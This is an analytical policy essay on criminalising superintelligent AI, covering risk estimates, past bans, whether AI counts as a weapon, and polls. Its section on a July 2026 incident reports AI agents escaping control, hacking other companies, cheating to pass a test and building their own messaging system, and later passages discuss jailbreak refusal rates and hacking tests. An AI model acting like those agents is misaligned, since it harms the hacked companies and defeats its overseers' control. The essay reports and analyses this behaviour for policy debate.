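| **Experts broadly agree on the probability** | A fatal drunk-driving crash | A nuclear explosion setting fire to the atmosphere |
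| **Experts disagree widely** | Another world war | AI escaping human control and killing everyone |

Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some scientists worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, the former British defence secretary Des Browne recalls that they calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. He points out that AI scientists today offer no such reassurance. He is right, but nobody has a calculation showing that an AI catastrophe is likely either.

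Without a precedent, estimates of the risk differ widely. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median respondent saw a 5% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. In a forecasting tournament the year before, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has called the danger less likely than an asteroid wiping out humanity, while Yampolskiy has put it at 99.9%. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024) gives its researchers' view that building smarter-than-human AI this decade would result in "an unprecedented catastrophe".

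Discussion has done little to narrow the gap. The tournament's participants debated the question for months without converging. In a later project, worried and sceptical forecasters spent eight weeks examining why they disagreed, but at the end the worried group's median estimate was still about 20% and the sceptical group's about 0.1%.

A safety record cannot settle the argument either. Ten years without a catastrophe would rule out only an annual risk above about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out an annual risk of 1% would take almost 300 years. These figures also assume that the risk stays the same each year, but AI systems are becoming more capable. For human extinction, people would see a clean record however high the risk had been, because nobody would be left to see any other.

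The sceptics are largely right that an AI catastrophe is speculative and unprecedented, but it is less clear whether this should weaken the case for a ban. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% amounts to about 30 million expected deaths. Disagreement about a ban can also be as much about AI's benefits as about its dangers. Someone could accept the superforecasters' estimate and still oppose a ban, for instance because they expect AI to cure diseases that would kill far more people.

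### Bans that came before any harm

Governments have sometimes banned a technology before it hurt anyone. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit. In 1995, governments agreed to a protocol banning laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, before armies had deployed them widely.

The two bans set no prison terms, and countries gave up little by accepting them. Ground-based missiles could already deliver nuclear warheads, and orbiting bombs had no commercial use. The laser protocol still lets armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, which is much more useful to them than blinding people.

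Human cloning is a better test, because some countries made it a serious crime. Nobody has ever produced a confirmed human clone, but after scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, many people feared that somebody would. Britain passed a law in 2001 with a maximum sentence of ten years for implanting a cloned embryo in a woman. In 2004, France made reproductive cloning punishable by up to 30 years in prison, longer than any sentence in the Sanders–Casar bill.

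The cloning laws are strong evidence against the sceptics' conclusion. The harm had never happened, and a doctor who offered cloning to infertile couples might have meant well. But people could easily picture what such a doctor proposed to do, and many found it repugnant in itself, so they didn't have to estimate the probability of a disaster.

| What the law forbids | Year | What people gave up | Maximum prison term |
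|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction in orbit | 1967 | Little, since missiles did the same job | None in the treaty |
| Lasers designed to blind | 1995 | Little, since other military lasers stayed legal | None in the protocol |
| Cloning babies, in Britain | 2001 | A possible fertility treatment | 10 years |
| Cloning babies, in France | 2004 | A possible fertility treatment | 30 years |
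| Superintelligence (US bill) | Proposed 2026 | Possibly trillions of dollars | 20 years |

Congress never passed a similar cloning law. In 2001 the House of Representatives voted 265 to 162 for a ban with up to ten years in prison, but the bill stalled in the Senate. It also prohibited cloning embryos for medical research, which scientists, patients' groups and biotechnology companies wanted to protect. Opposition to that part of the ban stopped the whole bill, even though hardly anyone in the Senate wanted cloned babies.

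Governments can restrict a valuable product because of a harm that is still only predicted. In 1974 two chemists predicted that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. *The AI Ban We Need* (Miotti, 2025) presents the recovery of the ozone layer as proof that the world can act quickly together against an existential threat. But spray-can manufacturers could switch to a different gas, and superintelligence has no such easy substitute.

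These few cases suggest that a technology's value may be a bigger obstacle to banning it than the lack of a past disaster. This is a problem for supporters of AI penalties, because a warning event might make the danger more familiar without making superintelligence less profitable.

### Laws that waited for a disaster

Lawmakers have often regulated profitable products only after people died. In 1937 the Massengill company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company had not tested whether the mixture was safe, and no law required it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Officials could seize the medicine only because Massengill had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it did not. The company paid a $26,100 fine, roughly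 $250 per death.

The following year Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Prosecutors later used the same law to convict John Park over the rats in his company's warehouse.

Congress could act so quickly partly because reformers had been promoting a bill since 1933. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* similarly recommends that governments build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI work, before they have the political will to use it. This is sensible, because people who disagree about the danger can still agree that being able to stop would be useful. But building an Off Switch would also take some political will, since companies would have to accept monitoring and governments would have to negotiate with one another.

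The sulfanilamide deaths also had an obvious cause, and afterward the country was still able to learn from them. Neither might be true of an AI disaster.

### The escape of July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face is the closest thing to a test of whether an AI warning event creates support for punishment. Cameron (2026), in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, described the attack as the work of a single agent. Fortunato (2026), in *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, later reported that around 1,200 agents were involved, and that they built their own messaging system and exchanged tens of thousands of messages.

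OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", but experts disagreed about its meaning. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, who said that the agent had not gone rogue but had cheated to do what it was asked. An AI that breaks into another company to do well in a test is still dangerous, but Woodward's explanation makes the incident sound like a software fault, and few people want to punish someone for that.

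Fortunato argues that the law has a similar difficulty. Liability rules depend on identifying an actor, an action and a harm, but the agents' behaviour came from thousands of interactions, each of which made sense on its own. Nobes and colleagues also found that people usually need to see serious damage and clear negligence before they want heavy punishment. In this case, the damage was small and the public could not easily tell who had been negligent.

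By early September, Anthropic and Meta had also acknowledged that their AI had escaped control and hacked other companies, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. In August, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in one of its models, the most dangerous rating in its own safety framework. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI then dismantled the team responsible for such assessments.

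Politicians responded quickly. Sanders and Casar cited the disclosures when they announced their bill on 3 September. They also pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each promised to stop or pause work if their systems outgrew their safeguards, and accused the companies of taking no meaningful steps to do so. Later that month, world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

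It is hard to say how much of this the July attack caused. The US government had already forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, so officials were worried about AI and hacking before the attack. The attack probably contributed, since Amodei names it as one reason he changed his mind and the bill's sponsors relied on it heavily. But in early December the bill was still a proposal, and the European Commission had not decided whether to open a formal investigation.

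The incident also gave opponents of a ban a narrower problem to fix. Townhall's *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026), a column published the week after the bill was announced, calls for regulation and better security instead. People who blame the break-in on a poorly secured test environment will want better security, and they may see no reason to ban the AI inside it.

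A warning event can lead to strict rules without killing anyone. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 caused no immediate deaths, but American regulators responded with much tougher and more expensive safety requirements. They already had the legal authority to impose them. In July 2026 no American agency had comparable authority over AI laboratories, so a similar response would first have required Congress to pass a law.

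### The case against waiting

Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, thinks governments should not need another incident to act. Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that a ban is enforceable today because only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the data centres are visible from space. Better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could change that within a few years, and might eventually let terrorists build superintelligence.

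After the July disclosures, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot". An article in The Spectator Australia compares the situation to early 2020, when Covid cases were few but doubling every few days, and argues that early action would avoid more drastic measures later. The comparison helps explain rapid growth, but Covid was already killing people and epidemiologists had studied many earlier epidemics, so their warnings were much less speculative.

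A clear warning may also never come. IST's *Q&A* (2026), an interview from a security and technology think tank, suggests that people would probably lose control of AI gradually at first, without obvious warning signs. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* questions the common assumption that a warning would be enough to make governments act.

If there is a 60% chance of a clear warning before any catastrophe, and a 50% chance that governments would then act in time, a policy of waiting has a 30% chance of working. These numbers are invented, but waiting is safe only if a warning and a timely response are both very likely. The 1938 drug law does not show that waiting is safe, because the victims of one bad medicine were a tiny part of the population.

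### Punishing on conjecture

Miotti's argument supports early rules more clearly than it supports long prison sentences. If the sceptical forecasters are right, an engineer who went to prison for breaking a ban would have endangered nobody. Many people would consider the sentence unjust, even if it deterred others.

Governments can also abuse laws against feared harms. Around the time of the First World War, many American states made it a crime to advocate violent revolution or join a group that did. California convicted Anita Whitney in 1920 for helping to organise the Communist Labor Party, although she said she had opposed violence. The Supreme Court upheld her conviction in 1927. Justice Louis Brandeis voted with the majority but warned against acting on fear alone: "Men feared witches and burnt women." The Court overruled the decision in 1969. A government with broad powers over "dangerous"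 AI could use them against a company it disliked, as some people suspect happened to Anthropic in June.

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, fears that a ban could end with a group of governments building superintelligence themselves, according to the Marketing AI Institute. He calls this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence" because governments already have armies and police. His objection is strong against any ban that exempts government projects. A ban that also covers governments avoids the problem in principle, but its enforcers would still have to resist using what they confiscated.

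Punishing someone who has caused no harm is easier to justify when the law sets a clear limit and the offender knowingly breaks it. A drunk driver who gets home without hurting anyone still has no good complaint about the fine. A limit on AI development, however, would rest on contested judgement rather than the decades of crash data that support the limit for drivers. That is a good reason to begin with licences, stop orders and fines, and to reserve long prison sentences for people who hide a project or defy a direct order.

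Lawmakers could also make the penalties expire unless they voted to renew them. Browne signed a 2025 statement that would instead keep superintelligence illegal until there was scientific consensus that it was safe and the public consented. Given how much experts disagree, that could mean a permanent ban. An expiry date would force legislators to re-examine the evidence, though they might not do so carefully. Congress put expiry dates on some surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act, then kept extending them for most of the next two decades.

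## Whether AI counts as a weapon

Few people object when the law punishes someone for keeping live smallpox virus without permission, even if nobody has caught it. Most people see the virus as a potential weapon, so they accept the punishment without having to predict what the owner will do. Sceptics of AI penalties doubt that the public will see language models the same way, since most people use them to write emails or fix code.

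International law does not settle whether AI counts as a weapon. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires member countries to check whether new weapons are lawful, but it does not define "weapon".

### Four meanings of "weapon"

Something is a weapon by design if its maker meant it to injure people or destroy things. A kitchen knife becomes a weapon by use when somebody stabs a person with it. Something that could kill thousands is a weapon by capability, whatever its owner intends. A government can also make something a weapon by legal listing, which means adding it to an official list of arms or banned materials.

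| | By design | By use | By capability | By legal listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | Only if enriched for a bomb | Only inside a bomb | Yes, if highly enriched and there is enough of it | Controlled as nuclear material |
| Smallpox sample | No | If someone releases it | Yes | Banned in the US without authorisation |
| Encryption software | No | Sometimes, as when criminals lock a victim's files | No | A munition in the US until 1996 |
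| Autonomous drone | If armed | If someone attacks with it | Depends on its payload and numbers | Usually, if armed |
| Advanced AI chip | No | Only indirectly | Not by itself | Controlled as dual-use |
| General language model | No | Increasingly | The best ones, for hacking | Unsettled |

Uranium is the easiest of these to classify by capability, because inspectors can measure its enrichment. Most power stations use uranium enriched to 3–5%, while bombs typically need about 90%. A smallpox sample is dangerous in any quantity because the virus multiplies.

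Whether a drone counts as a weapon can depend on what it carries. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (Whittlestone and Clarke, 2022) reports a strong case for counting swarms of armed, fully autonomous drones as weapons of mass destruction, but the same drones could inspect crops if they carried no explosives.

Whether language models count as weapons is unsettled in American law. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced export controls on the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply, but used export law against Anthropic's models a year later. The *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), a bipartisan US Senate bill on exports, has "Weaponizable Advanced Technology" in its full title. "Weaponizable" is a cautious word because it describes how somebody might use the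 technology without calling it a weapon.

### Banning by purpose and quantity

A treaty can restrict an object according to its purpose, without deciding whether the object is a weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. Lawyers call this test the general-purpose criterion. A laboratory may keep a small anthrax culture to test a vaccine, but several tonnes of dried spores would be illegal because no vaccine research needs that much. The ban also covers germs that nobody had created in 1972, so it doesn't go out of date as a list of banned germs would.

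The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 adds lists of chemicals and limits on quantity to the same criterion. It allows the use of chlorine to clean water but not to gas people. A country may hold no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous listed chemicals, and only for purposes such as medicine, research and protection against attack.

Applied literally to AI, the criterion would permit almost everything. A company that trains a model to write software has an obvious peaceful purpose, and founders who want superintelligence often say they want it to cure diseases. Many of their critics fear they will lose control of it, which could happen even if their intentions are good. Also, quantity, which inspectors can measure for anthrax, is a poor guide for AI because anyone with one copy of a model can make a thousand more.

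A modified version might work better, in which regulators ask whether the stated purpose needs such a capable system. Whittlestone and Clarke give AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of AI already advancing science. AlphaFold cannot break into a company's network, so a firm that wanted to design drugs would have to explain why it needed a model that could. "Quantity" could then mean the amount of computing power, which inspectors can measure, instead of the number of copies.

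This test would be hard to apply to a company that sells a general assistant, because the company could justify almost any ability by finding a customer who wanted it. A treaty could prohibit any system its builders cannot control, whatever its purpose, but inspectors would need a reliable way to test for control.

The biological convention also has no inspectors. Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system, and the United States rejected it in 2001. A ban that depends on purpose especially needs inspections, because a photograph of a fermenter does not show what its owner plans to grow.

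### When encryption was a munition

Until 1996 the United States kept strong encryption software on the same list as tanks and missiles. Encryption scrambles messages so that outsiders cannot read them, and for decades its main users were armies, spies and diplomats. Anyone who wilfully exported the software without a licence risked ten years in prison and a $1 million fine.

In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published the program's code as a book, taking advantage of the government's more lenient treatment of printed exports. The State Department had already ruled that a textbook containing encryption code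 could be exported freely but a floppy disk with the same code could not.

The controls also made internet users less secure. American companies sold software with deliberately weakened encryption abroad, and in 1995 the French computer scientist Damien Doligez cracked a message from the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days. Twenty years later, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak export keys, which attackers could exploit to read private traffic.

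President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the list of dual-use goods in late 1996. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the licensing rules for encryption code violated freedom of speech. The court withdrew that ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing.

Listing encryption as a munition did not stop it from spreading abroad or persuade the public that it was dangerous. But Zimmermann's program fitted on a floppy disk and ran on a home computer, while a frontier model needs expensive chips and often stays on its developer's servers. That is how Anthropic could cut off Fable and Mythos the same day the government ordered it to. Encryption is a much closer precedent for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The government could punish a company for publishing one, but it could not recover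 the copies.

### What the newest models can do

Hacking provides the best evidence that some language models are now weapons by capability. On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had spent five months building with the security firm SpecterOps. AISI's earlier networks contained a weak path for models to find, but *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as having no planted way in.

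*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the test network on all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute running the test had not seen in its earlier networks.

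The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Still, a government that owned such a model could also switch off its safeguards, and many real companies are probably less secure than Zero Energy. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a smaller but still large improvement. The model solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

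OpenAI has rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, and AISI said its own results supported the rating. OpenAI gives this rating only to models that can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Both criteria concern what a model can do rather than its purpose, so OpenAI classes Astra as dangerous even though it sells the model as a general assistant.

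OpenAI relies on safeguards to separate the two. It reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each new attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding within eight tries. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also watches accounts it considers risky, so the true odds could be quite different.

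Less capable models are already used as weapons. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used software made for testing a company's own defences, often with cheap open models. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new. For now, AI seems to make ordinary attacks faster and cheaper more than it makes new ones possible.

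Cryptography could change that. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that they had told the US government about cryptographic weaknesses they had found. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and that they had restricted access to the findings. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency, the government's codebreaking agency, wanted the companies to pause such research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The statement did not announce a pause.

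Thirty years ago the American government tried to control encryption software, and now it is trying to control research that might expose encrypted secrets. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, and the history of encryption supports her.

### The case that AI is not a weapon

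The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in 2018 that AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine than a weapon. Economists call such inventions general-purpose technologies, because they spread through the economy and make many other inventions possible. Combustion engines made tanks possible, but people don't consider every vehicle with an engine a weapon. Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, argues that countries gain most from these technologies by spreading them widely through their economies, not necessarily by inventing them first.

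Whittlestone and Clarke give examples of civilian uses of AI, including detecting breast cancer, forecasting electricity demand and predicting the spread of disease. These uses did not need a frontier model in 2022 and do not need superintelligence now. They are a good reason not to class all AI as a weapon, but they don't show that every AI system is harmless.

Hacking ability itself has a civilian use, since a programmer has to find a flaw before fixing it. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, as saying that AI "is enabling vulnerabilities to be found and fixed faster than ever". The maintainers of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, patched more than a thousand flaws in one month.

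Attackers may still have the advantage. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A bank that lets an AI rewrite its systems risks shutting itself down, while a criminal loses very little by accidentally breaking a victim's computer. After the Zero Energy results, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

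People rarely reclassify a useful product as a weapon after somebody kills with it. In 1995 Timothy McVeigh used ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser, in a bomb that killed 168 people in Oklahoma City. Farmers kept buying it, and Congress did not require buyers and sellers to register until 2007. If AI follows that pattern, even a lethal cyberattack might lead to licences and customer checks instead of a ban.

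### How ambiguity weakens punishment

A taboo can make governments punish an act they would otherwise tolerate, but there is no such taboo against large AI training runs. By April 2017, conventional weapons had killed hundreds of thousands of people in Syria's civil war, and the United States had not attacked the Syrian government in response. Then a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in one town, and within days the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base. Sarin has almost no peaceful use, and people have regarded poison gas with horror since the First World War.

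Offenders can also use this ambiguity to offer an innocent explanation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's responsibility in 1992. A government running a secret AI project could say that its data centre served hospitals, and this might be partly true.

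Suppose, using invented numbers, that inspectors start by putting the chance that a laboratory is working on weapons at 5%. If they find smallpox, which half of all weapons laboratories would have but only one in a thousand honest ones, the chance rises to about 96%. If they instead find a model that is good at hacking, which every weapons laboratory and 90% of honest AI companies would have, the chance rises only to about 5.5%. Possession can therefore be enough to convict in the first case but is nearly worthless as evidence in the second. A ban on specific acts, such as hiding chips, avoids this problem.

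Almost nobody loses anything from a ban on smallpox, but a broad ban on AI would take a useful product from a very large number of people. Those people vote, and the companies that supply them can afford lobbyists. The loss would be much smaller if the ban covered only systems more capable than today's, because people could keep the products they already use, though they would still lose whatever the next models might have done for them.

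### Why calling AI a weapon could backfire

Classifying AI as a weapon would remove some of this ambiguity. It would make chip controls and sanctions on rivals easier to defend, and voters might accept longer prison sentences. But governments want weapons, especially ones they think could decide a war.

The atomic bomb had both effects. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that a UN authority control all dangerous atomic work, with punishments that no Security Council veto could block. The United States offered to give up its bombs once the controls were in place. After Hiroshima nobody could call the danger speculative or doubt that the bomb was a weapon. The Soviet Union rejected the plan anyway, partly because it would have left the United States with the only bombs in the meantime, and tested its own bomb in 1949.

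*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how talk of an AI arms race weakens safety rules at home. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must drop safeguards to stay ahead of its adversaries. For example, when Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, supporters warned that America would lose the race to China without it.

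Abiri replies that a lead in AI does not last long enough to justify the risk. The gap in performance between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. This is a good argument against giving up safety for a few months' advantage, but it won't persuade leaders who think the first country to build superintelligence will win permanently.

The effect of treating superintelligence as a weapon probably depends on the country, and it may best deter the countries least likely to build it. Suppose a leading AI power values superintelligence at $500 billion as a commercial product and expects a $300 billion penalty for building it. If it comes to see superintelligence as a weapon, the penalty might double to $600 billion while the value triples to $1.5 trillion, which gives the country more reason to build it. For a smaller country with little chance of finishing first, the value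 might rise only from $20 billion to $30 billion. If its expected penalty rises from $15 billion to $60 billion because more governments join the sanctions, the smaller country gives up.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Nobody disputes that a drone built to find and kill people by itself is a weapon. If uncertainty about whether AI counts as a weapon were the main obstacle to strict rules on it, governments should have found it fairly easy to restrict such drones.

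Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty that contains the ban on blinding lasers. *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu, 2025) reported that they still disagreed about what counted as an autonomous weapon. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes a week of argument in 2025 over the word "identify". The draft definition at the time covered systems that could select and engage a target without a human operator.

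By December 2025 the draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covered systems that could "identify, select, and engage" a target. The addition of "identify" could narrow the definition, since an army might escape it by leaving identification to a person. The draft also describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of technology with "one or more weapons", so a language model would not qualify until somebody connected it to a weapon. The draft does not define "weapon", so it is unclear whether software that wrecked a power station would count.

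One clause resembles the general-purpose criterion. It would let countries keep autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war only for training and developing countermeasures, and only in the minimum quantity necessary. The quantity limit is sensible for drones, but it would do little to restrict copies of the software that flies them.

AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the treaty's 128 members agreed in September 2026 on a text that included a definition. They had not agreed on a ban. At a meeting the following week, Russia's delegate saw "big advantages" in autonomous weapons and no convincing reason for new restrictions, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. Another United Nations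 transcript shows that Türkiye called the definition merely descriptive.

The members met again in Geneva in November to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. About 100 countries supported legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). Armies had already used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East.

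Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the last night of the talks in detail, though he is not a neutral observer because he works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a promise to "negotiate" an agreement that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had gone. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the members would keep talking until 2028, with no commitment to binding rules.

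The result is strong evidence that classifying AI as a weapon is not enough to win agreement on binding rules. The countries that expected to gain most from autonomous weapons resisted such rules, and the talks had not reached the question of penalties. The treaty's procedure also matters, because its members decide by consensus and one country can block the rest. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of a landmine ban did in 1997 after failing to get one under the same treaty. The landmine treaty has had more than 160 members, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared a Russian invasion.

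Agreement on a ban could be easier to reach for superintelligence than for drones, because a superintelligence that escaped control would endanger the country that built it, while a drone mostly endangers the other side. Biological weapons have a similar drawback, since an epidemic can spread back to the attacker, and doubts about their military value helped persuade President Nixon to give up America's in 1969. Campaigners for a ban might therefore do better to present superintelligence as something no army could control than as the most powerful weapon ever made.

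## How much political support punishment has

In polls, majorities in the United States and Britain support banning superintelligence, at least until someone shows that it is safe. Pollsters have rarely asked whether people would also support the punishments needed to enforce a ban. The American and British governments have both declined to support a ban.

### Support for a ban

Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) surveyed American adults. Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows* (2025) reported a similar YouGov survey in Britain. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) reports a survey of likely American voters. Aguirre runs the institute, which campaigns for a ban. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) had voters choose between two policies at a time. Common Dreams,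 a progressive news site, reported a poll by the progressive firm Data for Progress on the Sanders–Casar proposal.

| Poll | Sample | Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, reported February 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Ban "smarter-than-human" AI models | 60% | Not reported |
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | 1,509 US adults | Pause AI that can outperform humans at most tasks until regulations are stronger | 67% | 16% |
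| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | 1,004 likely US voters | Prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support | 69% | 9% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely US voters | Ban systems more powerful than today's, or have no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same voters | Ban systems more powerful than today's, or set mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
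| Data for Progress, September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely US voters | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | 68% | 25% |

In the AI Policy Institute's results, support for a ban fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative changed from no regulation to mandatory standards. Many people who support a ban may simply want some kind of action. Similarly, 57% of the same voters preferred a ban on local data centres to data centres without AI rules, but only 38% preferred a ban to data centres with AI rules.

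Other pollsters have found the same preference for a middle course. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* gave Americans four options in September 2026. 47% wanted companies to slow down the development of powerful AI, while 30% wanted them to stop until somebody could evaluate its safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it.

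Probably between a fifth and a third of Americans are therefore committed to a broad halt. A ban on superintelligence alone could have much more support, because someone can want ordinary AI to continue slowly and still not want anyone to build superintelligence. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. That question is easy to agree with, but *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) also reported that over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligence.

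Support differs little between the parties. In the Data for Progress poll, 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans supported the proposal. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64% of Americans held that view and that few thought either party had an advantage in handling AI. A politician could take up the issue without opposing most voters in either party.

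### Support for penalties

There seems to be no published poll on whether somebody should go to prison for building a banned system that has harmed nobody. There also seem to be none on dissolving an AI company, imposing sanctions on a country that breaks an AI treaty, or bombing that country's data centres.

| Penalty | Closest question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prison | Criminal penalties for executives responsible for prohibited child-targeted AI or AI that causes catastrophic harm | 77% agree, 12% disagree |
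| Dissolution of a company | None known | |
| Sanctions | Export controls that keep AI from adversaries | 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats in favour |
| Military force | None known | |

In the Future of Life Institute's survey, voters agreed strongly with criminal penalties for executives more often (61%) than with prohibiting superintelligence (45%). When the institute made them choose between pairs of its principles, they picked criminal penalties 60% of the time and the prohibition 43% of the time. Punishing executives does not seem to be what puts people off the programme.

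However, the question combined two very different offences. Voters also ranked the institute's other principles about protecting children near the top, so many may have been thinking of chatbots that manipulate teenagers. The part about catastrophe covers only harm that has already happened, and the question left out sentence length and the engineers who work for the executives.

The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* found majority support among almost 6,200 Americans, many of them in Republican-leaning states, for penalising AI companies that cause harm. These penalties too would come after harm, and the experiments on luck and blame suggest that people would be more lenient before any harm had occurred.

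A simple survey could measure how much of the support for punishment depends on a disaster. Half the sample would read about an engineer who knowingly helped to build a banned system, which inspectors found before it did any damage. The other half would read a version in which the system caused a thousand deaths. Pollsters would then ask everyone to choose a penalty, from none to 20 years in prison, and compare the two halves' answers.

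There is also some evidence of reluctance to coerce AI companies. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank with funding from technology companies, published a February 2026 poll of 1,976 American adults. In it, 47% considered penalising Anthropic government overreach, while 29% considered it necessary for national security (ITIF, 2026). Respondents also opposed using emergency laws to make AI companies comply, by 45% to 35%. But Anthropic was resisting military uses of its models at the time, so the government wanted to punish it for being too cautious. People might be much more willing to support using the same powers against a reckless company.

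### The bill in Washington

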